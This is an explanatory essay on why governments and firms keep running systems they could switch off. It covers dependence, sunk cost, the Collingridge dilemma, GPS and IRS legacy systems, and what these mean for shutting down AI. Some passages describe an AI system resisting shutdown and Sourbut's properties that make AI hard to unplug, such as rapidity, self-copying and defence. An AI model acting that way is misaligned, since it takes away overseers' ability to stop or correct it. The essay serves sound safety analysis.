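# Why institutions keep running systems they could switch off, and what this means for shutting down AI

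## What does it mean that a system can be stopped but will not be?

In a shutdown, people deliberately stop a running system, whether for a few minutes or for good. Governments, banks and utilities keep some systems running for decades even though they have the physical power and good reasons to stop them. This matters for artificial intelligence because human shutdown is one of the safeguards people count on as AI systems come into wide use.

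American welfare administration is one example. In *Computadores, Ferramentas, e Razão Humana*, the Portuguese translation of an argument from the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1991) described how government used computers to centralise welfare and monitor millions of recipients for fraud. The task did not require this. Neighbourhood caseworkers could have used their own judgement, and a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level, might have removed much of the need for welfare offices. But the large computing apparatus created interests in maintaining it, and Weizenbaum thought that these soon became a serious barrier to change, even where good reasons for change accumulated later. He named no agency and gave no figures, so the example only illustrates the pattern.

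### What a shutdown needs

Suppose an official in such an agency suspects the computer of cutting off families who qualify for help. Four conditions must be met before it is stopped. Somebody must notice the harm and trace it to the system. Somebody must have the means to stop it, which here could be as simple as a power switch. Somebody must have the authority to give the order. And whoever gives the order must be willing to bear the consequences, which here include a great many people not getting their payments.

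Stopping a system requires someone to notice a problem and to have the means, authority and willingness to act. Noticing and means depend largely on information and engineering, while authority and willingness depend on law, organisation and politics and can be missing even when the off switch works. A system is technically stoppable when someone has the physical or software means to stop it. It is practically stoppable only when someone with those means also has the authority to stop it, would decide to do so, and could accept the consequences. A system that can be stopped but will not be is technically stoppable but not practically stoppable.

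Stopping authority is the recognised right of a person or body to order a shutdown without first asking others. It tends to fail because it is spread across several people. For example, the operator can reach the switch but needs the director's permission, the director needs the minister's, and the minister wants legal advice. An organisation can run for years without giving anyone stopping authority.

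Willingness to stop a system depends heavily on dependency, the degree to which other activities fail or degrade when the system stops. It also depends on whether there is a fallback, a staffed and practised way to keep the essential service going without the system. An agency whose caseworkers still issue some payments by hand can switch off a faulty computer much more freely than one that let its caseworkers go ten years ago. Decision-makers also differ in their stopping threshold, which is how probable a harm must be before they would order a shutdown. They may also be influenced by sunk cost, the money already spent that no decision can recover.

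Two similar problems need different remedies. The first is that an AI system might itself resist shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the engineering task as designing agents that shut down when a button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The second is that some systems have nobody who can stop them. Bitcoin's software runs on thousands of computers in many countries, under no common management. A government can ban its own citizens from taking part, but the rest of the network keeps running. Banks and ministries also spread their systems over several machines and sites, so that one breakdown is less likely to halt everything. However, their machines have an owner who knows where they are and can order all of them off.

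### Kinds of stopping

"Turning it off" can refer to quite different acts, and an institution may manage one of them and not another.

| Act | What the institution does | Example in a welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the system for a time and intends to restart it | Staff hold back one night's payments while they check them |
| Restricting | Keeps the system running with fewer functions, users or powers | The computer goes on paying benefits but no longer flags fraud |
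| Rolling back | Returns to an earlier version | Staff reinstall last year's eligibility program |
| Replacing | Moves the work to another system | A new computer system takes over the files |
| Retiring | Ends the system for good, with no successor of its kind | A negative income tax makes the case files unnecessary |

A pause requires only that the agency and its clients get through a short gap, so even institutions that could not cope with a permanent stop can pause a system. Rolling back works if someone has kept the older version and it still works with the current data. Replacing a system carries a switching cost, the future cost of moving to its successor, and the old system often has to keep running during the move. An agency could therefore be able to pause its computer on any night of the year but be unable to retire it within a decade.

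When an organisation replaces one AI model with another, it stops using the first model but continues to use AI. This is adequate if the concern was a fault in the first model, but it doesn't address a concern about the organisation's reliance on AI. When customers use a model over a network, it also matters who stops it. In a provider cut-off, the AI company ends access to the model, whereas in customer removal, an organisation removes the model from its own systems and work while everyone else continues to use it.

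### Too fast to stop in time

The idea that people might be able to switch off a machine but fail to do so dates from the early years of computing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can intervene in a man-made machine at any moment. He argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can stop the car. Wiener had recent evidence that machines could outperform their makers. Checkers programs that learned from past games played markedly better than their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

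Wiener then distinguished the power to act from the information that would prompt the act. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine may not know, "until too late, when to turn it off". Ordinary machines can present the same problem. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

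That owner has the switch, the right to use it and every reason to do so, and lacks only timely knowledge. Wiener's examples are thus mostly failures to notice a problem. Better information can address them, and so can a pre-authorised trigger, a condition fixed in advance that stops a system automatically or obliges an operator to stop it. A limit on unsold stock would have saved the factory. Wiener came closer to describing a failure of willingness in an aside about slavery. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman owner, who kept the full legal right of command but got little use out of it.

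### Too embedded to remove

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) cited Wiener's article and shifted the discussion from fast machines to entrenched ones. He pointed out that large organisations were already relying on programs they did not understand. Some programs of the day were based on explicit theory, so a user who doubted a result from the mathematics program Mathlab was, programming errors aside, disputing a known piece of mathematics. But many programs that managers, governments and armed forces relied on had no such basis. Weizenbaum called them "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked, and he had in mind programs used for target selection in Vietnam and war games in the Pentagon.

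In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so entangled in a structure that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". Bringing computers into a complex activity may therefore be an "irreversible commitment". Carr (2008) reproduces the central passage in *Eliza's World*, an essay written after Weizenbaum's death.

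The full argument explains how an organisation gets into this position. It starts with a limit on how fast people can pass work to one another. Bank clerks sort growing piles of cheques through the night against a legal deadline, and fall behind. The bank could change the task or reorganise the people, but it buys a computer instead, which removes the pressure to change anything else. The bank then grows in ways that only computers can support. Weizenbaum told a similar story about air defence. In 1947, the engineer Jay Forrester wrote a memorandum for the US Navy on using digital computers as combat centres. He later recalled that hardly five officers at the time would have believed a machine could do such work. Within a decade, air combat had become too fast for human staffs to manage, and the United States had built SAGE, a continental computerised air defence system.

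Weizenbaum did not think that computers had been necessary at the outset. The United States had supplied armies around the world and built the atomic bomb without digital computers, and he denied that American banking would have collapsed if they had failed to arrive in time. But banking had since taken a form that depended on them, and he expected vast confusion and possibly chaos if every computer suddenly vanished. Other systems that nobody dares to stop may also be essential only to the way an institution now provides a service, even if the service itself is essential to the public. A fallback would provide the service another way, but new tools, as Weizenbaum observed, often eliminate the older ways of doing the work.

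Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage, and found that it read just as well. No modern society could remove printing or the alphabet, but Kelly thought people were better off with both, so he saw indispensability alone as no reason to worry. Kelly is right that depending on a system does not make it harmful, but dependency does make shutdown a poor remedy if harm appears.

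Weizenbaum half admitted a weakness in his claim when he called it virtually a tautology. Defining an indispensable system as one that nobody can remove without ruin does not help us tell which systems are indispensable and which only seem so to the people who run them. He also allowed that no one could know for certain whether the doors that the computer had closed would stay closed. He took irreversibility seriously as a possibility, but whether it holds for a given system has to be determined from evidence.

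### From drift to a list of causes

A much starker version of the idea found new readers in 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage on dependence in his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage, which Joy had come across in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called the crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

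Kaczynski began by assuming that machines could do everything better than people. In his account, people leave more and more decisions to the machines because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". People drift into this dependence without choosing to hand over power or having machines seize it. When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, and he seems to have meant it as reassurance, but getting used to gradual change is also how people become dependent in Kaczynski's account.

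Kaczynski's passage is conjecture, not based on an actual case, and it assumes that humanity would die if the machines were turned off. Institutions usually face smaller choices, one system at a time, and can pause or restrict a system that they could not retire. Kaczynski also treated "the human race" as a single decision-maker, which hides the question of who has the authority to stop a system. He returned to it in a second scenario, where people do keep control. In that scenario, the average person controls machines such as a car and a home computer, while a "tiny elite" controls the large systems. A system may therefore have an off switch that the people it harms cannot use.

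More than twenty years later, officials at the British foreign ministry asked a visitor whether an AI that became too dangerous could simply be unplugged. The visitor turned the answer into an essay. Oliver Sourbut (2023), in *Can't we just unplug it?*, listed six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to see the growing power, or the harm it is leading to.
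- Robustness: the system has enough spare parts or copies to survive the loss of some of them.
- Dependence: removing the system would damage other things that people value.
- Defence: weapons, propaganda or legal protection shield the system.
- Expansionism: the system grows or copies itself, as a computer virus does.

Rapidity and imperceptibility keep people from noticing in time that a system should be stopped, which was the problem Wiener raised. Robustness and expansionism weaken the means of stopping it, as do defences that consist of weapons, while legal protection weakens the authority to stop it. Dependence leaves the off switch intact but changes the consequences for the people who press it. Sourbut held that any one of these six properties can prevent a shutdown if it is strong enough. A slow, well-understood machine in a single locked room, with no defences and no copies, could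 therefore still be impossible to stop in practice if people depended on it enough.

In this account, dependence discourages a shutdown in two ways. Removing the system would destroy something valuable, which makes a shutdown less attractive to anyone weighing it up. It also gives whoever would lose that thing, perhaps a livelihood or a comfort, a reason to fight the shutdown, as with the interests around Weizenbaum's welfare computers. Sourbut therefore responded to the officials' question by asking who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging. Agreement is difficult even when the danger is fairly clear. In energy production, for example, people who agree about climate risk still disagree over who should give up what. Agreement becomes harder when the danger is more ambiguous. Sourbut acknowledged that the essay left this side of the problem undeveloped.

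Sourbut expected dependence on AI to cause trouble before most of the other properties did, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. Customers become dependent because they find the product useful, and developers have a commercial reason to encourage them, so dependence doesn't require any cunning by the AI. The essay recommended avoiding dependence on increasingly capable and unproven systems or, failing that, preparing in advance to reduce the damage a shutdown would cause.

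## How does stopping become too costly to choose?

Stopping a system causes some loss even if the alarm turns out to be false. Whether to stop depends on the probability of harm if the system keeps running (p), the size of that harm (H), the share of it that stopping would avert (r) and the loss from stopping itself (C). Leaving the system on means an expected loss of p × H. Stopping it means losing C for certain, plus an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × H from the harm that stopping doesn't avert. It is therefore better to stop when p × r × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is above the stopping threshold, C/(rH).

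A hypothetical benefits agency has a payment computer that may contain a serious fault. If the fault is real, it will do $10 billion of harm to families who lose money they need. Stopping now would avert 80% of that harm, or $8 billion, because the computer has already sent out some wrong decisions. The agency still employs caseworkers who can issue payments by hand, so a shutdown would cost only $40 million. Switching the computer off is therefore justified if the chance that the fault is real is at least $40 million divided by $8 billion, or 0.5%.

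Now suppose the agency has let those caseworkers go. The computer and the possible fault are the same, but a shutdown would leave millions of people without payments, at a cost of $2 billion, so the threshold is now 25%.

Suppose the agency's director bears the full burden of a shutdown, through the agency's budget and public anger, but only a tenth of the harm from the fault, because most of it falls on the families. Both thresholds are then ten times as high for the director.

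| Situation | Cost of stopping | Threshold counting all the harm | Threshold for a director who bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fallback staff | $40 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Without fallback staff | $2 billion | 25% | 250% |

No probability can exceed 100%, so a director with a threshold of 250% would leave the computer on even with proof of the fault. A shutdown would cost the director $2 billion and save $800 million. In general, an institution will never stop a system while its threshold is above 100%. The threshold could fall below 100% again if the agency rehired enough caseworkers to bring the cost of a shutdown below $800 million, or if a new law made the director answer for more than a quarter of the harm. Strong enough evidence would then lead to a shutdown.

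The rule is a simplification. It treats a sure loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad, which a cautious public body might not accept, and it measures hunger and money on the same scale. It also considers only a full shutdown or doing nothing, when there is often a cheaper option. Suppose the agency without caseworkers could pause the computer for a day while engineers look for the fault, at a cost of $20 million, and that this would avert a tenth of the harm on average. The threshold for pausing would be only 2%, so an agency with a 5% suspicion should pause the computer, even though it should not yet shut it down for longer.

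Waiting for better evidence can make a shutdown harder to justify, because r usually shrinks in the meantime. If the agency without caseworkers waits until a shutdown could avert only 20% of the harm, its threshold rises from 25% to 100%. Wiener's operators are an extreme case, because by the time they are certain they should turn the machine off, r is close to zero.

### Why the cost rises

In 1980, David Collingridge described a conflict between knowing about a technology's harms and being able to control them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, calls this the best-known statement of a basic problem in managing risk. Early on, people do not know enough about the harms to regulate effectively, because the technology is still changing and its effects appear only when people use it on a large scale. By the time they do know enough, the technology is part of economic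 and social life and is hard to change, so in the stopping rule, p becomes clear only as C rises.

Suppose the agency's engineers estimate the chance of a serious fault at 1% in the computer's first year and, after a decade of complaints, at 20%. In the first year, with caseworkers still in place, the threshold for stopping is 0.5%, so the agency should stop the computer. In the tenth year, without caseworkers, the threshold is 25%, so the agency should keep it running, even though a fault is now twenty times as likely. An agency that used a fixed threshold of 10% would make the wrong decision in both years.

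The example also suggests that acting on weaker evidence, while little would be lost by stopping, could make the dilemma less severe. This is harder for a new technology than for a faulty computer, because stopping a technology early means giving up its future benefits, which belong in C and are often as uncertain as its harms.

Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover, and any damage should be small and cheap to repair. People should also keep a wide range of alternatives open. In the benefits agency, caseworkers might process a small sample of claims by hand every month, which would expose faults in the computer and keep the staff in practice.

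Keeping alternatives open costs money every year but rarely brings a benefit. Suppose the caseworkers cost $30 million a year and the agency expects to need a shutdown once in fifty years. Having them saves $1.96 billion in that shutdown, or about $39 million a year on average. They are worth keeping, but in 49 years out of 50 the director sees only the cost of employing people whose work the computer could do. Responsibility for such choices is an open question in technology policy. Genus and Stirling returned to Collingridge's work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* because of current concerns about accountability in innovation.

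Stopping also becomes more costly as technologies come to depend on one another, which Collingridge called entrenchment. In one of his cases, lead in petrol, carmakers designed engines for leaded fuel and refiners organised production around it, so neither could easily change without the other.

The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David studied a related process, increasing returns, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Arthur modelled people choosing in turn between two technologies that both improve with use. A chance run of early choices can put one so far ahead that later users have no reason to pick the other, even if it would have served them better had it been as widely used. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Other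 economists have disputed whether any rival layout was much better, but the process can keep a technology in place whether or not a better one exists.

Increasing returns matter for shutdown because users consider only their own costs when they join. If a housing office starts checking tenants' incomes against the benefits computer, it saves itself some clerical work, but the agency then has another group of people to consider before switching the computer off. This raises C, and no one, including the housing office, has to pay for the increase at the time.

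Skills are also slow to rebuild. Former caseworkers forget procedures and find other jobs, the rules change, and new recruits have never calculated a payment themselves. An agency may therefore be unable to make the payments on time even if it has a fallback plan and the budget to staff it. Researchers have begun to measure skill loss among people who work with AI.

### Money already spent

The rule counts only future costs. If the agency spent $3 billion building its computer, that money is a sunk cost and is irrelevant to the decision. The switching cost counts because the agency can still avoid it by keeping the old system. People easily confuse the two because a system that was expensive to build is often expensive to replace.

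Politicians openly appeal to sunk cost. In 1981, Senator Denton defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a large canal project, by arguing that ending it after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) quoted him before reporting experiments on whether such reasoning affects what people do. They acknowledged that the waterway's defenders may have had other motives, but thought it telling that the defenders chose this argument in public.

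In one experiment, students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the funds. Other students read that the company had not yet started and could spend its last $1 million on a radar-invisible plane, and only 10 of 60 agreed. The second group may have pictured a cheap and inferior aircraft, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million for a third group, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the third group had to spend the full $10 million, while the first needed only a tenth of that to finish, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of past spending from that of future cost.

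In a field experiment at a university theatre, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. After leaving out six people who bought as couples, they counted how many tickets each buyer used. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 group. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they used. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays, and each had fewer than 20 people, so this is modest evidence of an effect that faded after about six months.

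Past spending may also affect how people judge the facts. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average estimate was 41 out of 100 among those who had already spent money on it and 34 among those who hadn't. If officials judge their own systems this way, they may underestimate p as well as overstate the case for continuing.

The best-known experiment on escalation of commitment is less secure. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. In 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates to act as a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to a division when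 they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. Staw's explanation was that people put in more money to justify their own earlier decision.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, ran the task in Polish with 365 participants and found no effect of personal responsibility. People gave more to the division that was doing well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this failed replication and a mixed result from 2022. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, tested 400 people online. Those who had made the first choice themselves gave a failing division $8.41 million on average, while those who had inherited that choice gave $6.99 million. But people who had made the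 first choice gave a successful division more, $11.49 million, so failure reduced their commitment. Dhanda and colleagues found a bias towards one's own choices, but did not reproduce Staw's result that people invest more after their own failures.

The wider evidence suggests that sunk costs have a moderate effect that varies a great deal. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from studies that varied how much money people had already spent. The average effect was about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ from one another. For decisions about whether to put more into a project, it was 0.44, with a plausible range from 0.27 to 0.62. In these decisions, unlike at the theatre, the effect was stronger after a long delay, and familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it. It was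 weaker among people who were not students, so the average may overstate the effect on ministers and executives. Some of the reviewed studies found no effect. In one, households in Zambia that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more.

Researchers who study computer projects have relied on similar experiments. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, Wang and Keil (2005) called escalation a serious management problem and set out to combine the many laboratory studies, because nobody had yet estimated the size of the effect across them. Such studies can isolate a cause better than the history of a real software project, where managers may continue for several good and bad reasons at once. However, their participants risk neither their jobs nor a public service.

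Company takeovers provide some evidence that organisations make the same mistake as the theatregoers, even with a lot of money at stake. When a buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares, a rise in its share price before the deal closes makes the purchase more expensive, for reasons that may have little to do with the business it is buying. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* reports research by Guenzel, which found that attachment to sunk costs in such deals reduced resales of the acquired businesses by 8% to 9%. The effect did not appear in deals that fixed the price in dollars. It also seems too small to explain decades of refusal to stop.

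Reputation may explain some of what looks like faulty reasoning. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found that people persist partly to protect their reputation and relationships, and that escalation fades when there is no audience or obligation. Voters also reward decision-makers who stay committed. A minister who expects to lose votes by cancelling a project faces a real future loss, so persisting can be sensible for the minister. The public may lose much less from the cancellation, in which case the minister's threshold is too high for the same reason as the director's in the example.

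People who want a project to survive can also use past spending deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quoted a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, the executive said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the industry. A nearly complete plant does cost less to finish than a new one costs to build, but the plan was to reach that stage before anyone had compared the costs and benefits of the whole project. Secrecy can have a similar effect. Few people were free to debate the American spy-satellite program Misty while its cost rose.

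### A switch the United States gave up

The United States once used a feature called Selective Availability to degrade the civilian signals of its satellite navigation system, the Global Positioning System (GPS). It did this worldwide, for national security reasons. During the 1990s, civilian readings could be wrong by as much as 100 metres, according to *Progressive generations of satellites from GPS II/IIA to GPS III*, a government account of the system's modernisation. President Clinton ordered the feature off in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved tenfold that day.

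The satellites could still degrade the signal after 2000, so only policy prevented the government from doing it again. In September 2007, President Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation to stop buying satellites with this capability. The next generation, GPS III, would not have it, so the government would eventually lose the capability as new satellites replaced old ones. The government's page on *Selective Availability* explains that this would make the decision of 2000 permanent, and states that the United States has "no intent to ever use Selective Availability again".

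Civilian use was part of the reason. According to the same page, the 2000 decision was meant to make GPS more responsive to civil and commercial users, and uncertainty about the signal concerned civilians worldwide. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) presented the later decision as a commitment that users could count on GPS for peaceful activities. These are arguments for making the service more useful and trustworthy, not claims that civilians had become so dependent on GPS that the government could no longer bear to degrade their signal.

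The military also had less need of the feature. When Clinton announced its end in 2000, he cited threat assessments that this would have minimal impact on national security, and said the United States had demonstrated that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region. Many civilian users could already correct much of the error with signals from ground stations. Degrading the signal everywhere would therefore prevent little harm that regional denial could not, and it would inconvenience users worldwide. In the stopping rule, r had fallen while C had risen. Civilian dependence probably contributed to the decision but does not fully explain it, since the government kept a more precise way to deny the signal.

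The GPS decision also shows why a provider might make a service harder to interrupt. An airline or a surveying company has more reason to invest in GPS equipment if it trusts that the government will not degrade the signal, and removing that capability from the satellites makes the promise more credible than a policy that a later president could reverse. But as users build more on the promise, they stand to lose more from any later interruption.

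### When refusing to stop is right

Many refusals to stop a system are correct. Suppose the benefits agency has no caseworkers and thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious fault. Stopping the computer would cost $2 billion and avert an expected $400 million of harm. The families the shutdown was meant to protect might be among those it hurt most. Even at a 25% chance of a fault, three out of four such shutdowns would be false alarms. A director who refuses may be serving the public well, and a high threshold for stopping is not in itself a sign of bias or cowardice.

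This is a good defence of today's decision, but it does not excuse the earlier decisions that made stopping so difficult. If the agency dismissed its caseworkers without considering how that would affect a later shutdown, the director can be right to keep the computer running now and still have good reason to rebuild the fallback. The director's threshold is justified only if it includes the future costs and harms to everyone affected and rests on estimates that somebody has checked.

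One way to remove the influence of past spending is to ask whether a successor who took over the agency today, with no stake in its history, would keep the computer running. This is more useful than asking whether the agency would build the same computer again, because even if it would not, stopping the computer could be disastrous now that so many people depend on it. An organisation can also give the review to someone who did not make the original decision. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation, rather than on students, and found conditional support for it. Changing the reviewer is not always enough, however, because the new one may inherit the old director's incentives.

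It therefore helps to calculate the threshold twice, once for the decision-maker and once for everyone. At a 60% probability of a fault, stopping the agency's computer would avert an expected $4.8 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion. The director, who bears a tenth of the harm, would count only $480 million of it and leave the computer on. By contrast, a safety regulator who takes all the blame for the harm but bears only a tenth of the cost of a shutdown would have a threshold of 2.5%, and would stop the computer too readily. If the threshold for everyone is above 100%, stopping would do more damage than the fault, so it is right to leave the system on until somebody finds a cheaper way to stop it.

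C should be estimated carefully, because the estimate often comes from the people who run the system and would lose most if it were removed. Weizenbaum's warning about calling a system indispensable by definition also applies to this estimate. If the true cost of stopping the benefits computer were $500 million instead of $2 billion, the threshold would be about 6%, and a director with a 10% suspicion should stop it. The agency could test its estimate by pausing the computer for a few hours on a quiet day and having staff make payments without it. A short pause won't reveal everything that would fail in a long one, but it would provide some evidence for a figure that may otherwise be a guess.

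Officials can also write down their threshold before any alarm, along with the values of C, H and r used to set it. They may later have good reasons to raise it, for example because another service has come to depend on the computer. If they raise it only after the evidence has passed it, and cannot point to a change in any of those values, they have probably decided to keep the system running regardless of the evidence.

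## Why do governments still run computer systems from the 1960s?

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has twice listed the old systems that most need replacing. For the second list, published in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies to name their worst systems and scored the resulting 69 on attributes such as age, running cost and security. Of the 11 with the highest scores, eight use outdated programming languages, seven have known security weaknesses, and four rely on unsupported hardware or software.

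| Department or agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Plan for the old system | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | None | None |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | None | No full schedule |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Partial | No full schedule |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Partial | No full schedule |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Full | 2028 |
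| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Partial | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | Partial | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Partial | No full schedule |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Full | 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | None | None |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | Full | 2027 |

Only two of these systems date from the 1960s. Only three of the 11 have a full plan for what will happen to the old system once its replacement works. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the list, said in an interview that an agency that builds a new system without planning how to turn off the old one may end up maintaining both (GAO, *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?*, 2025).

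GAO's first list, from 2019, contained ten systems that together cost about $337 million a year to run, according to Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*. By February 2025, agencies had modernised three of them. These belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025). GAO keeps the systems' names secret so that attackers can't use the list to choose targets, which makes it hard to tell what the three successes had in common. At least one did not start from a complete plan, because the Office of Personnel Management had still not shown GAO one in May 2023. Success in one project also doesn't show that a department can manage the next, since the Defense Department owns the oldest system on the new list and has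 no plan to modernise it.

GAO has nevertheless pressed for better plans since 2016, when it recommended that the White House budget office tell agencies to identify the systems they need to modernise. The budget office never did, so in 2025 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring plans by law. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, which would make agencies list their old systems and plan to retire, update or modernise them sooner (FedScoop, 2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 8408 (119th)* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

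### What would happen if the tax agency turned off its master file

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept individuals' tax accounts in the Individual Master File since the 1960s. Auditors have documented the attempt to replace this system unusually well, although it is not on the 2025 list. Treasury's two entries on that list appear to be related tax systems, the Business Master File and the Integrated Data Retrieval System, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*.

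The IRS has the means to switch the file off tonight. The IRS's *Individual Master File* (2026) describes how the file is processed in nightly batches. Returns, payments, corrections and other transactions accumulate during the day. At night, programs check them, post them to taxpayers' accounts, settle the balances and then analyse each account to determine whether the taxpayer should get a refund or a notice. If the IRS skipped a night in a quiet month, refunds and notices would probably go out late, and the programs could catch up. If it stopped the runs for good, payments would still arrive, but no account would show them, and the IRS would have no normal way to work out who was owed part of the more than $640 billion it refunds each year.

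Other systems would then begin to fail. The IRS lists 37 connections between the file and other systems and organisations, including the Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau. Some of these are minor, such as feeds to auditors and a security log. But more than 60,000 IRS employees handle taxpayers' cases every day using the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which also depends on the file. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) concludes that virtually all IRS applications depend on the file's output, directly or indirectly.

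The IRS could avoid this by building a replacement first, but it would have to know exactly what the old programs do. Programmers wrote many of them in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and have amended them for decades as tax law changed. The tax code sets out what people owe, but not every decision programmers made about the order of calculations, unusual accounts or badly formatted data. Engineers are still extracting such logic from the old code, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. Fewer new staff know the old languages, and many of the employees who do are old enough to retire.

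The IRS is therefore replacing the file in pieces. It began with two programs that post transactions, settle accounts and decide on refunds. The IRS's *Individual Master File Individual Tax Processing Engine* (2024) says that reproducing these programs is critical to retiring the file. The replacement, written in Java, a modern programming language, has to produce the same output as the old programs, so engineers fed both the same data and investigated every difference. Some differences came from errors in the new code and others from faults or inconsistencies in the old file, so even a correct new program could fail to match.

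*The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), describes this work. The new engine at first took 4.6 hours to do work it had to finish within three, and engineers solved this by giving it more of the mainframe's capacity. Defects were harder to fix. The IRS wanted the engine to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running it alongside the old programs from April to December 2024. By September 2023, the team knew it would miss this target. Two months later, the chief information officer approved starting the parallel run anyway and fixing defects during it.

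The tax calendar made this riskier. The parallel run would not cover the peak filing season, so the new engine would not process one until after it had taken over in January 2025. The IRS would also have to keep the old programs ready as a fallback. It decided to wait until the 2025 filing season was over. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reported the decision and the potential cost. That was a lot to spend on a delay of about six months, but a failure in the spring could have held up refunds for millions of households.

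The new engine went into use in mid-2025 and has run consistently since, so even the core of a system this old can be replaced. But the rest of the Individual Master File was still running in May 2026. The IRS had not finished converting the programs that prepare transactions for posting, and was just about to start on those that finalise accounts.

### Why the replacement stops before the old system does

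The IRS abandoned one attempt to replace its old system in 2009 and began the current one the same year. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion and expected to finish in fiscal year 2028. In The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, former acting commissioner Michael Faulkender joked that the IRS had spent 35 years being five years away from modernising its computers. One important milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023. At one point the IRS suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to more urgent work.

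In March 2025 the IRS paused its 23 modernisation programs, and three months later it showed GAO a draft plan to replace them all with nine new initiatives. Some work on the master file continued, and the new engine went live that summer, but many other projects stayed paused or were ended. According to MeriTalk, the IRS also lost 31% of its IT staff during 2025 and dissolved the office that helped oversee modernisation.

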